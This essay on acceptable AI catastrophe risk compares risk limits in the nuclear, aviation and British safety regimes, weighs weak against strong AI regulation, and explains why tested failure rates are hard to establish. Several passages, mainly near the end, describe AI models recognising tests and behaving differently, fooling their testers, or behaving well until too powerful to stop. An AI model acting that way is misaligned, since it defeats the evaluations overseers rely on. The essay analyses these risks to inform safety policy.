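| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
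| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.01% |

A 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe gives about a one-in-four chance of catastrophe within 30 years. To keep the 30-year total below 0.1 percent, the yearly risk would have to stay below about one in 30,000. As *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* (2021) explains, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives nearly the right answer when the result is small. When the result is larger, this method overestimates the total, giving 30 percent for a 1 percent yearly risk over 30 years.

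Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A 90 percent success rate is one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. The mathematician Terence Tao extended the idea to everyday dangers in *Nines of safety* (2021). He defines the number of nines as −log₁₀ of the chance of failure, so fractions are possible. One round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, has about 0.8 nines, and three rounds have about 0.4.

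Facing the same yearly risk for ten years removes about one nine of safety, and facing it for a century removes about two. An independent precaution adds its own nines to the total, which is equivalent to multiplying the failure rates, as described earlier. Seatbelts roughly halve deaths in car accidents, so they add about 0.3 nines.

Tao warns that this arithmetic assumes each repetition is independent. Suppose nine workers in ten always do a task perfectly and the tenth always fails. If a manager picks one worker at random, having that worker do the task 100 times is no riskier than having it done once. Some AI risks may be like this. If the main danger is that the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, most of the risk falls in a few years rather than accumulating over a century. Misuse of released models seems more like a risk that recurs every year.

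### Targets in other industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) justified its safety goals by comparison with risks people already ran. One goal is that the average person living near a plant should face a risk of quick death from a reactor accident no higher than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. A matching goal limits the risk of cancer death to 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Each year, about 50 Americans in 100,000 died in accidents and 200 in 100,000 died of cancer, according to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*. The goals are therefore one in 2 million a year for quick death and one in 500,000 a year for cancer death, the same figures that Kadak (2008) gives.

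Calculating deaths around a plant is difficult, so the NRC also uses two simpler figures. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000 years. If 100 reactors each had exactly a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 1 percent a year, or 26 percent over 30 years. The public can tolerate that risk because core damage does not necessarily kill anyone. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of one reactor's core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. No comparable containment exists for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

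The goals were never binding regulations, though they influenced many later decisions. The commissioners considered giving the core-damage figure the same rank as the health goals, according to NRC (2000). One argument against this was that the agency's mission was to protect the public, while protecting the reactor was the operator's responsibility.

Under FAA guidance for airliners, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. Regulators derived this limit from the record at the time, which was about one serious accident per million hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems, which gave one in 10 million per hour. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided by 100. The one in a billion limit therefore applies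 to each kind of failure, and the risk for the whole aircraft may be a hundred times higher.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed a scheme with two limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues describe the version British nuclear regulators use, in which a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The HSE looked at risks that people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, and noted that one in a million is very small compared with the general risk of dying, which averages about one in 100 a year over a lifetime. Its upper limit is ten times higher for workers, who have some choice and are paid.

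Between the two limits, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They have to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A safeguard that costs £1 million and prevents harm worth £800,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British rule would probably require it. Critics call the rule vague and say it discourages innovation.

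*Upper bounds on tolerable risk* points out that most fields set their limits so that failures almost never happen, even where far less is at stake than human extinction. But Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A regulator who wanted to copy another industry's limit would therefore have to choose among limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

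Risk limits that get stricter as the number of deaths rises are no help for accidents that could kill everyone. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, one in 10 million for 100 people, and one in a billion for 1,000. Extended to 8 billion people, the same formula would allow about one chance in 60 billion trillion a year. Nobody designed the formula for that scale, and no one could show that any technology met such a limit.

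The British limits for individuals apply better to extinction risk. If an event would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A yearly extinction risk above one in 10,000 is therefore unacceptable by the British standard, and a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would be ten times too high. The limit applies even if the loss of all humanity is no worse than 8 billion separate deaths, and anyone who thinks it is worse should want a lower one.

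### Proposed limits for AI

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told the US Senate that developers should have to show that their systems are safe before releasing them, as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. He admitted that "safe" was still too vague a requirement and gave no number. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes his later argument that if society accepts one nuclear meltdown in 10 million years, it should accept an extinction risk of only one in 100 million to one in a billion.

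Russell's derivation is loose. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports his meltdown figure as one in a million, and both versions are far stricter than the NRC's one in 10,000 for core damage, which makes his limit for AI too strict. But he then makes the figure only 10 to 100 times stricter for extinction, which is too lax because extinction would kill vastly more people than any meltdown. His answer is still defensible on different grounds, because at one in 100 million a year, the expected number of deaths would be about 80 a year worldwide.

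Russell adds that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits a yearly extinction risk of about 0.1 percent. Some company leaders have put the risk at 10 percent or more, which would make the systems at least ten million times too dangerous. The estimates may differ because they cover different periods, since a 10 percent chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.1 percent a year.

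Russell has also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence (NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Extinction and an accident that kills 50 people need different limits. The HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at an industrial site intolerable if it is likelier than one in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use about the same number of casualties to define a catastrophe but set no limit on its likelihood.

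No AI law in force sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, and no leading developer's published framework appears to. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define when a severe risk would become intolerable, but they could base the definition on a model's capabilities instead of the likelihood of harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for limits based on capabilities and makes risk estimates optional. The FRONTIER Act would have risks weighed against benefits but gives no figure for either. xAI's 2025 framework did set a numerical target, which was for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 of certain forbidden requests. That target limits how often one safeguard fails, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on who makes the requests and what they do with the answers.

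Koessler and colleagues think capability limits should be derived from an acceptable probability of harm. For instance, a regulator might decide that no single model may raise the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. Analysts would then estimate how many people might attempt an attack and how much a model's help would improve their chances. The capability level at which the estimate passed 0.01 points would trigger stronger safeguards. Setting the risk limit first would stop a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing its own results. But it would also give the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and estimates of AI risk are uncertain enough to make that easy. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions for now, but not to settle them automatically.

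### Where the risk starts

How much a patchwork has to achieve depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* lists three company leaders' estimates of the chance that AI will do catastrophic harm to humanity: 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 percent from Elon Musk of xAI and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 5 percent for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events.

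These numbers describe different harms over different periods, and none comes from a tested method, but they show how much the task depends on the starting estimate. Suppose the target is a total risk of 0.1 percent over the whole period in which people develop superintelligence. Someone who starts at 10 percent needs a hundredfold reduction, or two more nines. Someone who starts at 1 percent needs a tenfold reduction, and someone who starts at the superforecasters' median needs roughly a fourfold one. If each partial measure independently halved the risk on every route, these reductions would take seven, four and two measures respectively. So two people who agree about what every measure does could still disagree about whether the patchwork is adequate.

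Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, estimated how the chance of an AI takeover depends on what governments and the leading AI company do. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he put it at about 7 percent if governments reach a strong international agreement that allows a long slowdown, about 20 percent if governments do little but the leading company is willing to use its lead to work on safety, and about 45 percent if that company doesn't take the danger very seriously.

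These are one researcher's judgements, and much higher than most of the estimates above, but they are useful because they show that a measure can be valuable and still inadequate. Going from 45 to 7 percent would be an enormous gain, but it is only a sixfold reduction and would leave the risk at 70 times a target of 0.1 percent. By that standard, even a regime much stronger than today's patchwork would be inadequate if Greenblatt's numbers are right, while a few good partial measures might be enough if the superforecasters' numbers are.

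### A fixed limit

Russell argues that a developer should not release a system without proving that its risk is below a set figure. One advantage is that governments choose the figure before anyone has a financial stake in a particular model. Society already treats reactors and airliners in roughly this way, although the NRC's goals are useful without being binding rules.

Critics can reasonably object that nobody can measure AI risk precisely enough to check it against Russell's limit of one in 100 million. The objection is weaker against having any limit at all. When credible estimates start at several percent, a regulator doesn't need much precision to see that they exceed one in 10,000.

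A risk limit that covers only some developers may make the world less safe. Suppose a country stops its most careful laboratory because the laboratory's estimated risk of 0.2 percent is over the limit, and a laboratory abroad with a risk of 2 percent takes the lead. The limit could still be right if other countries were likely to copy it, or if stopping the careful laboratory slowed everyone who learns from its work.

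### No failure is tolerable

Some who expect superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, including MIRI, object to any plan that relies on learning from failures, because the first serious one might kill everyone. The history of aviation supports part of this argument, since investigators had decades of crashes to learn from as flying became safer. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) reports that commercial airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, or seven nines of reliability, but that it took 50 years to cut the death rate per distance travelled by a factor of about 100.

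Taken literally, "no failure" would require infinitely many nines, which Tao points out no activity can have. Refusing to build advanced AI also has risks. For example, an unbuilt system could have stopped a pandemic. The position makes more sense as a demand that developers have strong evidence a system is safe before they build it, because they can't collect that evidence from accidents afterwards.

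Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that the first failure need not be final because humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one that doesn't act as people intend. He compares it to Kim Jong Un, whose country has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. But much stronger states hold North Korea in check, so the comparison works if an unaligned system appears among many others that are about as capable and still under control, but not if it is far ahead of everything that might restrain it. Many smaller failures are survivable, as the unauthorised cyberattacks of the past year showed, so a rule of zero failures makes sense only for the few routes that could end in extinction.

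### Reducing risk until the costs outweigh the gains

Economists usually prefer to compare costs and benefits instead of fixing a limit on risk in advance. By this standard, a safeguard is worth adding if it prevents more harm than it causes, counting lost benefits as harm. James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, and many people died as a result. A rule that delays a medical discovery by AI could also lead to deaths.

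Extinction can outweigh everything else in the calculation. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel calls this "Pascal's mugging", a term philosophers use for arguments in which a tiny chance of a vast loss justifies any sacrifice. He worries that people will use it to end debate and that society will bankrupt itself "chasing phantom risks". He would rather make advocates show empirically that the problem exists and that their solution would work.

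Broughel's objection applies when the calculation includes people who might live in the future. If saving a life is worth $10 million, roughly what American agencies assume, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves eight expected lives among people alive today. That is worth $80 million, which would not bankrupt anyone. If the calculation also includes ten thousand trillion possible future people, the same cut is worth $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy. Broughel is right to distrust such estimates, because multiplying that many lives by a probability nobody can check can justify almost anything.

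His objection has much less force against the estimates that experts give. Someone who believes the risk is several percent isn't reasoning from a tiny chance, and cutting the risk by one in 10,000 is worth about $8 trillion even if we count only people alive today. Broughel accepts that strict rules can make sense when a danger is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as software that makes dangerous pathogens easy to produce. His dispute with Russell is therefore mostly about how likely extinction is.

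Demanding empirical proof also works better for some dangers than others. Researchers can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but regulators can't wait to observe an extinction before they act. Broughel expects warning signs to appear first. He also favours resilience over prevention. By resilience he means markets and growing wealth that help society cope with whatever happens. In his table of eight scenarios, resilience is the best choice in four and prevention is never clearly better, even where the risk is existential and cheap to prevent. He reasons that a ban might hold back careful developers and leave the field to malicious ones. That could happen, but wealth is little use after an extinction, so prevention should usually be the better choice when an existential risk is cheap to prevent.

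### Any reduction is worth having

Tao suggests that people judge a precaution by how many extra nines of safety it adds, not by whether it can fail. This is the most natural defence of a patchwork. A set of partial measures that cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent would save 400 million lives in expectation, and it would be strange to reject them because they weren't a treaty. The argument also doesn't require people to agree on an acceptable level of risk, which they may never do.

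Someone has to settle how low the remaining risk should be before deciding whether to continue developing superintelligence. A surgeon who cuts the death rate of an operation from 10 percent to 5 percent has done something valuable, but a healthy patient should still refuse the operation. Similarly, a law can be well worth passing and still leave superintelligence far too dangerous to keep developing.

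As long as the risk is a percentage point or more, people who hold any of these four views could vote for the same audit law, though they would disagree about whether developers may keep building in the meantime. Anyone who supports a measure only because it reduces risk is assuming that it doesn't replace a stronger one. A law that cuts the risk by a tenth is not worth having if it uses up the political attention that could have produced a law that halved it.

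## Whether weak measures lead to stronger ones

A weak law that takes political attention away from a strong one does harm only if the strong one had a real chance of passing. Suppose a strong law would halve the risk and has a 40 percent chance of passing in time, so on average it removes 20 percent of the risk. Legislators could pass a weak law now that removes 10 percent, and the strong law would replace it if it passed. If the weak law leaves the strong one's chance at 40 percent, the average reduction rises to 26 percent. If it lowers that chance to 25 percent, the average reduction is 20 percent, the same as without the weak law. If it lowers the chance further, the weak law makes things worse. But if the strong law never had more than a 20 percent chance, passing the weak law removes at least as much risk on average, even if it ends the strong law's chance entirely.

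A patchwork's value therefore depends partly on how it affects the chance of later measures. Two patchworks with the same gaps could differ greatly in value if one is leading to measures that close those gaps and the other has led people to think the problem is solved.

### How an early law can help or hinder

Weak measures can make stronger ones easier to write and pass. Officials who spend two years reading safety frameworks learn which promises mean something, and incident reports give legislators evidence they would otherwise lack. Companies that have already hired compliance staff have less reason to fight the next rule, which may also seem less radical once some regulation exists. Legislators can also copy from other states. The Illinois law on frontier models started from the laws of California and New York, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence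 accountability bill*.

An early law can also make stronger ones harder to pass. Voters may feel that the government has dealt with the problem, and advocates who spend a year on a disclosure bill lose that time for anything stronger. Firms that have learned to comply cheaply, or that sell audits under the existing rules, may defend those rules against stricter ones. A federal law can also prevent states from setting stricter rules, as the FRONTIER Act might have done in three areas before Trahan rewrote it.

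Some people make the opposite mistake and hold out for too much. Waiting for a better bill makes sense only if one is likely to come. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) describes writers who believe that AI could kill thousands or millions of people and want narrow laws against such disasters, but oppose the narrow bills that legislators introduce.

Weak rules can even reduce safety directly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer who builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both spend money on safety and share the revenue. If a regulator sets a low minimum for the specialist alone, the developer can cut its own spending, knowing that the specialist must still reach the minimum. The finished product may then be less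 safe than it would be without the rule. In one numerical example with three specialists, this happened to two of the three products. Setting a minimum for the developer as well prevented it.

The model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can add to, which fits medical errors better than loss of control. The model is still a reason to doubt proposals that regulate only the uses of AI and exempt the developers of general models. Most of the frontier laws apply to developers, so they avoid this problem.

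### Dickens on weak regulation

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) believes governments should ban superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. He expects weak rules to give very little direct protection against a system with the wrong goals, because a system clever enough to kill everyone could also fool its testers. He sees mostly indirect benefits. Governments can't enforce a ban without knowing who can build advanced AI, and a weak law can start monitoring this. Published tests and whistleblower protection also make the public more likely to hear about frightening behaviour while there is still time to act.

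Dickens is much less sure that small rules make politicians readier to accept large ones. He found cases where strong regulation followed weak regulation and cases where it didn't. Even where it did, growing public concern could have caused both the weak and the strong regulation. The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a bigger one. The results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. Even clear results would be weak evidence, because a person deciding whether to do another favour is not much like a legislature, where members change and lobbyists oppose new rules.

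He gives no figure for how much risk weak rules remove. He concludes that weak rules are good but strong ones are "a lot better", and he would rather put extra effort into strong rules because there may not be much time. He also calls his arguments far from definitive and has some sympathy with people who would put weak rules first.

His treatment of crowding out is more useful than the ranking. An organisation needed almost no resources to support SB 53 publicly, and no stronger bill was competing with it. An organisation that assigned its whole staff to the bill for a year would have had to give up its other work. A law can therefore be worth endorsing even if it isn't worth campaigning for.

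Dickens regards export controls on chips as having almost no downside, because they slow development abroad and ease competitive pressure. One reader, alesziegler, replied that they damage the goodwill needed for international cooperation. If so, export controls could reduce risk now but make a treaty with China less likely, an effect that a count of current safeguards would not capture.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois audits

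In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report focused largely on transparency. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, a much less demanding bill from the same state senator.

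Illinois then went further than California by requiring audits. Its SB 315 passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, and Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Developers will have to publish redacted summaries of the annual audits and send the full reports to the state, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $3 million per violation.

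The audits were the most disputed part of the bill. TechNet, a group of technology executives, complained that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told CBS News that legislators kept the audits partly because small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. So existing expertise made a stronger rule easier to pass, although much of it came from the market rather than from earlier laws. California's new standards for auditors may weaken TechNet's objection in the next state that considers such a bill.

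Illinois lawmakers say the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). They hope this makes their rules a national standard in practice.

The Illinois law is the best example so far of AI laws getting stronger, but it is a modest one. California's failed SB 1047 would also have required annual audits, so Illinois has enacted part of an earlier proposal. None of the three states has adopted that bill's shutdown requirement. Illinois legislators also postponed the requirement to hire an auditor from 2027 to 2028, and Congress could override the law before then.

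### Colorado, Brussels and Anthropic

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination, not catastrophe. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, it required businesses to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assess the systems' effects and run risk-management programmes. According to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*, industry and Governor Jared Polis objected very soon after it passed. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. Broadband Breakfast reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued, but Colorado changed the law before any court ruled.

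The replacement, which Polis signed in May 2026, removed all three duties. Mondaq's *Colorado Hits Reset On AI Regulation* reports that legislators adopted a working group's proposal almost word for word. Under the new law, businesses must tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them. Someone who is turned down can get an explanation within 30 days, correct wrong data and ask for a review by a person with the authority to change the result.

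PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift of attention from the technology to its results. That is partly fair, because a right to human review is more definite than a duty of reasonable care, and National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the new law no longer exempts small businesses. But a rejected applicant sees only one decision, while an assessment of the whole system, which businesses no longer have to carry out, might have found that it was rejecting thousands of people unfairly. The sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

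The EU has kept its rules for high-risk systems but delayed them. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit were due in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices were due in August 2027 and now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendments tightened another part of the law by adding bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery.

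In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety framework's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new framework adds regular risk reports, so Anthropic increased disclosure while giving up a limit on its conduct.

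One difference between the measures that grew and those that shrank is who has to comply. The Colorado and EU rules would have applied to thousands of employers, banks and insurers, while the Illinois law covers a handful of companies, two of which, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported it. Another difference is that the Colorado and EU duties had not yet started. Businesses could already estimate what the rules would cost, but nobody had benefited from them yet, so nobody would notice losing them. The same will be true of the Illinois audits until they start in 2028.

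Anthropic's promise was easier to remove than any law because the company needed nobody's permission. Anthropic had also promised to stop alone, and stopping hurts a company most when its rivals keep going. A law that stopped every developer in a country at once would avoid some of the pressure from rivals, but not the pressure from developers abroad.

The less hopeful explanation is that rules last only when they cost developers little. SB 53 mostly asks large developers for documents that several of them were already publishing, and an annual audit costs little compared with a training run. If cost explains the pattern, the state laws may keep getting stronger only until one of them would delay a valuable model. These cases are too few to show which explanation is right, and several may be true at once.

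### American drug law in 1906, 1938 and 1962

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines and made sellers name certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine and alcohol. It didn't require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't.

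Congress passed a new law the next year, requiring companies to show the FDA that a drug was safe before they sold it. Congress strengthened the law again in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, had caused severe malformations in around 10,000 babies worldwide. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve it before it went on sale. Previously, a company could start selling a drug if the agency didn't object in time.

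The weak early laws helped in two ways. They created an agency whose inspectors recovered nearly all of the elixir that patients hadn't yet drunk, and the 1938 law let an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, delay American approval of thalidomide until the danger became known. As a result, the United States had few of the cases.

Disasters mattered at least as much. Reformers had been trying to pass a new drug law since 1933 and got one only after the elixir deaths. The 1962 law grew out of a Senate investigation into drug prices. Its most famous requirement, proof that a drug works, would not by itself have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. But legislators were in a hurry after the thalidomide disaster and passed the bill they already had, which supports Leicht's advice to have AI proposals ready for a crisis.

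But strengthening drug law took 56 years, from 1906 to 1962, and depended on disasters that the country survived. People could also identify the cause and take the product off the shelves. If the first AI disaster kills everyone, nobody will be able to pass a stronger law. A lesser disaster could also be irreversible if it involved an open-weight model. Drug law is therefore an encouraging precedent for preventing fraud, cyberattacks and small accidents, but a poor one for preventing extinction.

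### The doomed climber

If governments act mainly after disasters, preventing small ones might seem unwise. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, defend something close to this. They ask us to imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. We shouldn't give it to her. Applied to AI, Cappelen and colleagues' argument has four premises:

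1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. If we adopt safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle because it seems sound but its conclusion, that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures, is highly implausible. They ask their opponents to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to safety in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make it more dangerous.

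A weaker first premise would still leave a problem. Suppose that without safeguards, a failure is certain and would kill 10,000 people. With safeguards, the chance of failure falls to 10 percent, but by then AI is powerful enough to kill 10 million. Expected deaths have risen from 10,000 to one million. Someone who rejects the first premise must therefore believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows.

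Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can keep preventing disaster. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, which limits its reliability. Keeping a powerful system safe also requires precision, whereas the system can do great damage by acting at random. And even if safeguards keep pace with the danger on average, one period in which they fall behind is enough for a disaster, which will be worse the later it comes.

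These points are good reasons to expect failure if companies keep building more powerful systems for ever. They are much less convincing over a period of 20 years, which people could use to find better methods or agree on limits. The climber gains little from a delay because she only uses it to keep climbing.

A different reply to the second premise is that we can limit the damage when failures happen. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it, and that protection against harm can also affect the timing of failures. They allow that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage, like handles on a rock face that a climber can also grab as she falls. Screening orders for synthetic DNA seems better still, since it limits what a dangerous model can do without making the model more useful.

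Another reply is that a small early failure may not prevent the large one. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now the first place attacked, but we should obviously save the village anyway. They classify this as an objection to the third premise. It works better against the second, because the first attack gets worse while the total number of deaths falls.

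They answer that AI disasters aren't fixed in advance like this, and that losing the village might make the town protect itself. That could happen, but the argument then depends on people responding well to the early failure. The unauthorised cyberattacks of the past year were a kind of early failure, though far less severe than one causing 10,000 deaths. They led to a voluntary accord while development continued.

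The third premise is true of only some measures. In a forum discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that the paper overlooked pausing, which many people who fear superintelligence regard as the main safety measure. A pause stops the climb, and the paper mentions a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of its argument. Training that makes a model reliable enough to sell is much more like chalk. Companies will pay for that kind of safety whatever governments do, so a government that refused to regulate would mostly be giving up the other kinds.

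In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein recommend using AI accidents to win a ban on more powerful systems. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to let serious accidents become more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, and that a very large one might come too late to act on. They would rather build a movement against advanced AI around the jobs it destroys.

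Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense. They want people to work harder at turning accidents into policy after they happen. They also doubt that anger about jobs would produce a worldwide ban, since unemployed Americans have little influence on Chinese policy. The Luddites failed to stop the textile machines, though some local restrictions have lasted, such as New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol.

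Laws on incident reporting and whistleblowers fit this answer well, because they can turn near misses into evidence without anyone having to die, and they do little to help a company sell a more powerful model. But they work only if there is something to report. Sterri and Skjelbred think the biggest problem with relying on accidents is that a dangerous system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop, in which case there would be no near misses and no stronger law.

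## How to tell whether a patchwork is adequate

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the safeguards work. If the yearly risk were 1 percent, which would be intolerable by the standards of other dangerous industries, 99 years in 100 would still pass without a catastrophe. Near misses are more informative, but the most dangerous systems may produce none. Anyone judging a patchwork therefore has to rely largely on tests of its parts, and on arguments about whether the parts together provide enough protection.

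### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a filter faces n independent trials and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this "rule of three", the record supports a failure rate below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent means that a filter with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20.

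Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million. If one failure occurs, the 0.1 percent threshold requires about 4,700 trials instead.

The trials also have to be independent and typical of real use. A laboratory might test a filter with 30 dangerous questions, each reworded 100 times. If the filter treats every rewording of a question alike, those 3,000 tests amount to 30 independent ones, which can show only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. Tests also can't be typical of attackers' requests, because attackers keep changing their requests until one works.

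Nobody can apply the rule to the world as a whole, because each year is only one trial. It would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that the yearly risk is below one in 10,000.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the rule of three, showing that a program fails no more than once in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected testing several versions of a program less thoroughly and multiplying their failure rates, because this assumes that the versions fail independently, and nobody could run enough tests to confirm that at such low rates.

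Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone starts out thinking every failure rate is equally likely, and a program then runs for t hours without failing, they should put its chance of running another s hours without failing at t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Greater confidence requires evidence from outside the test, such as the record of similar programs or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini looked at several such sources and thought they fell far short of supporting a failure rate of one in a billion.

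Both papers are about what people can know in advance rather than what engineers can build. Critical software on airliners has had an excellent record for decades, so some of it was probably as reliable as its designers hoped. But testing alone could not have shown that before the aircraft flew.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. They can therefore test whether a model stays within a limit of one dangerous answer in a million ordinary requests, but not whether it stays within a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years.

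### Why AI is harder to test

A clean record is evidence about one model in one set of conditions. When a developer trains a successor, or gives the same model new tools or longer tasks, much of that evidence no longer applies. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended their access, built new tests from the failures, and later restored limited access. It concluded that tests should resemble real use, including how long the tasks last. That is sensible, but the next model may be able to work for longer than anyone has tested.

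Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but an AI model might learn similar behaviour in training. If it did, three thousand trials without a failure would not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

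Guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This helps as long as developers can measure the recognition, for example in the model's written reasoning.

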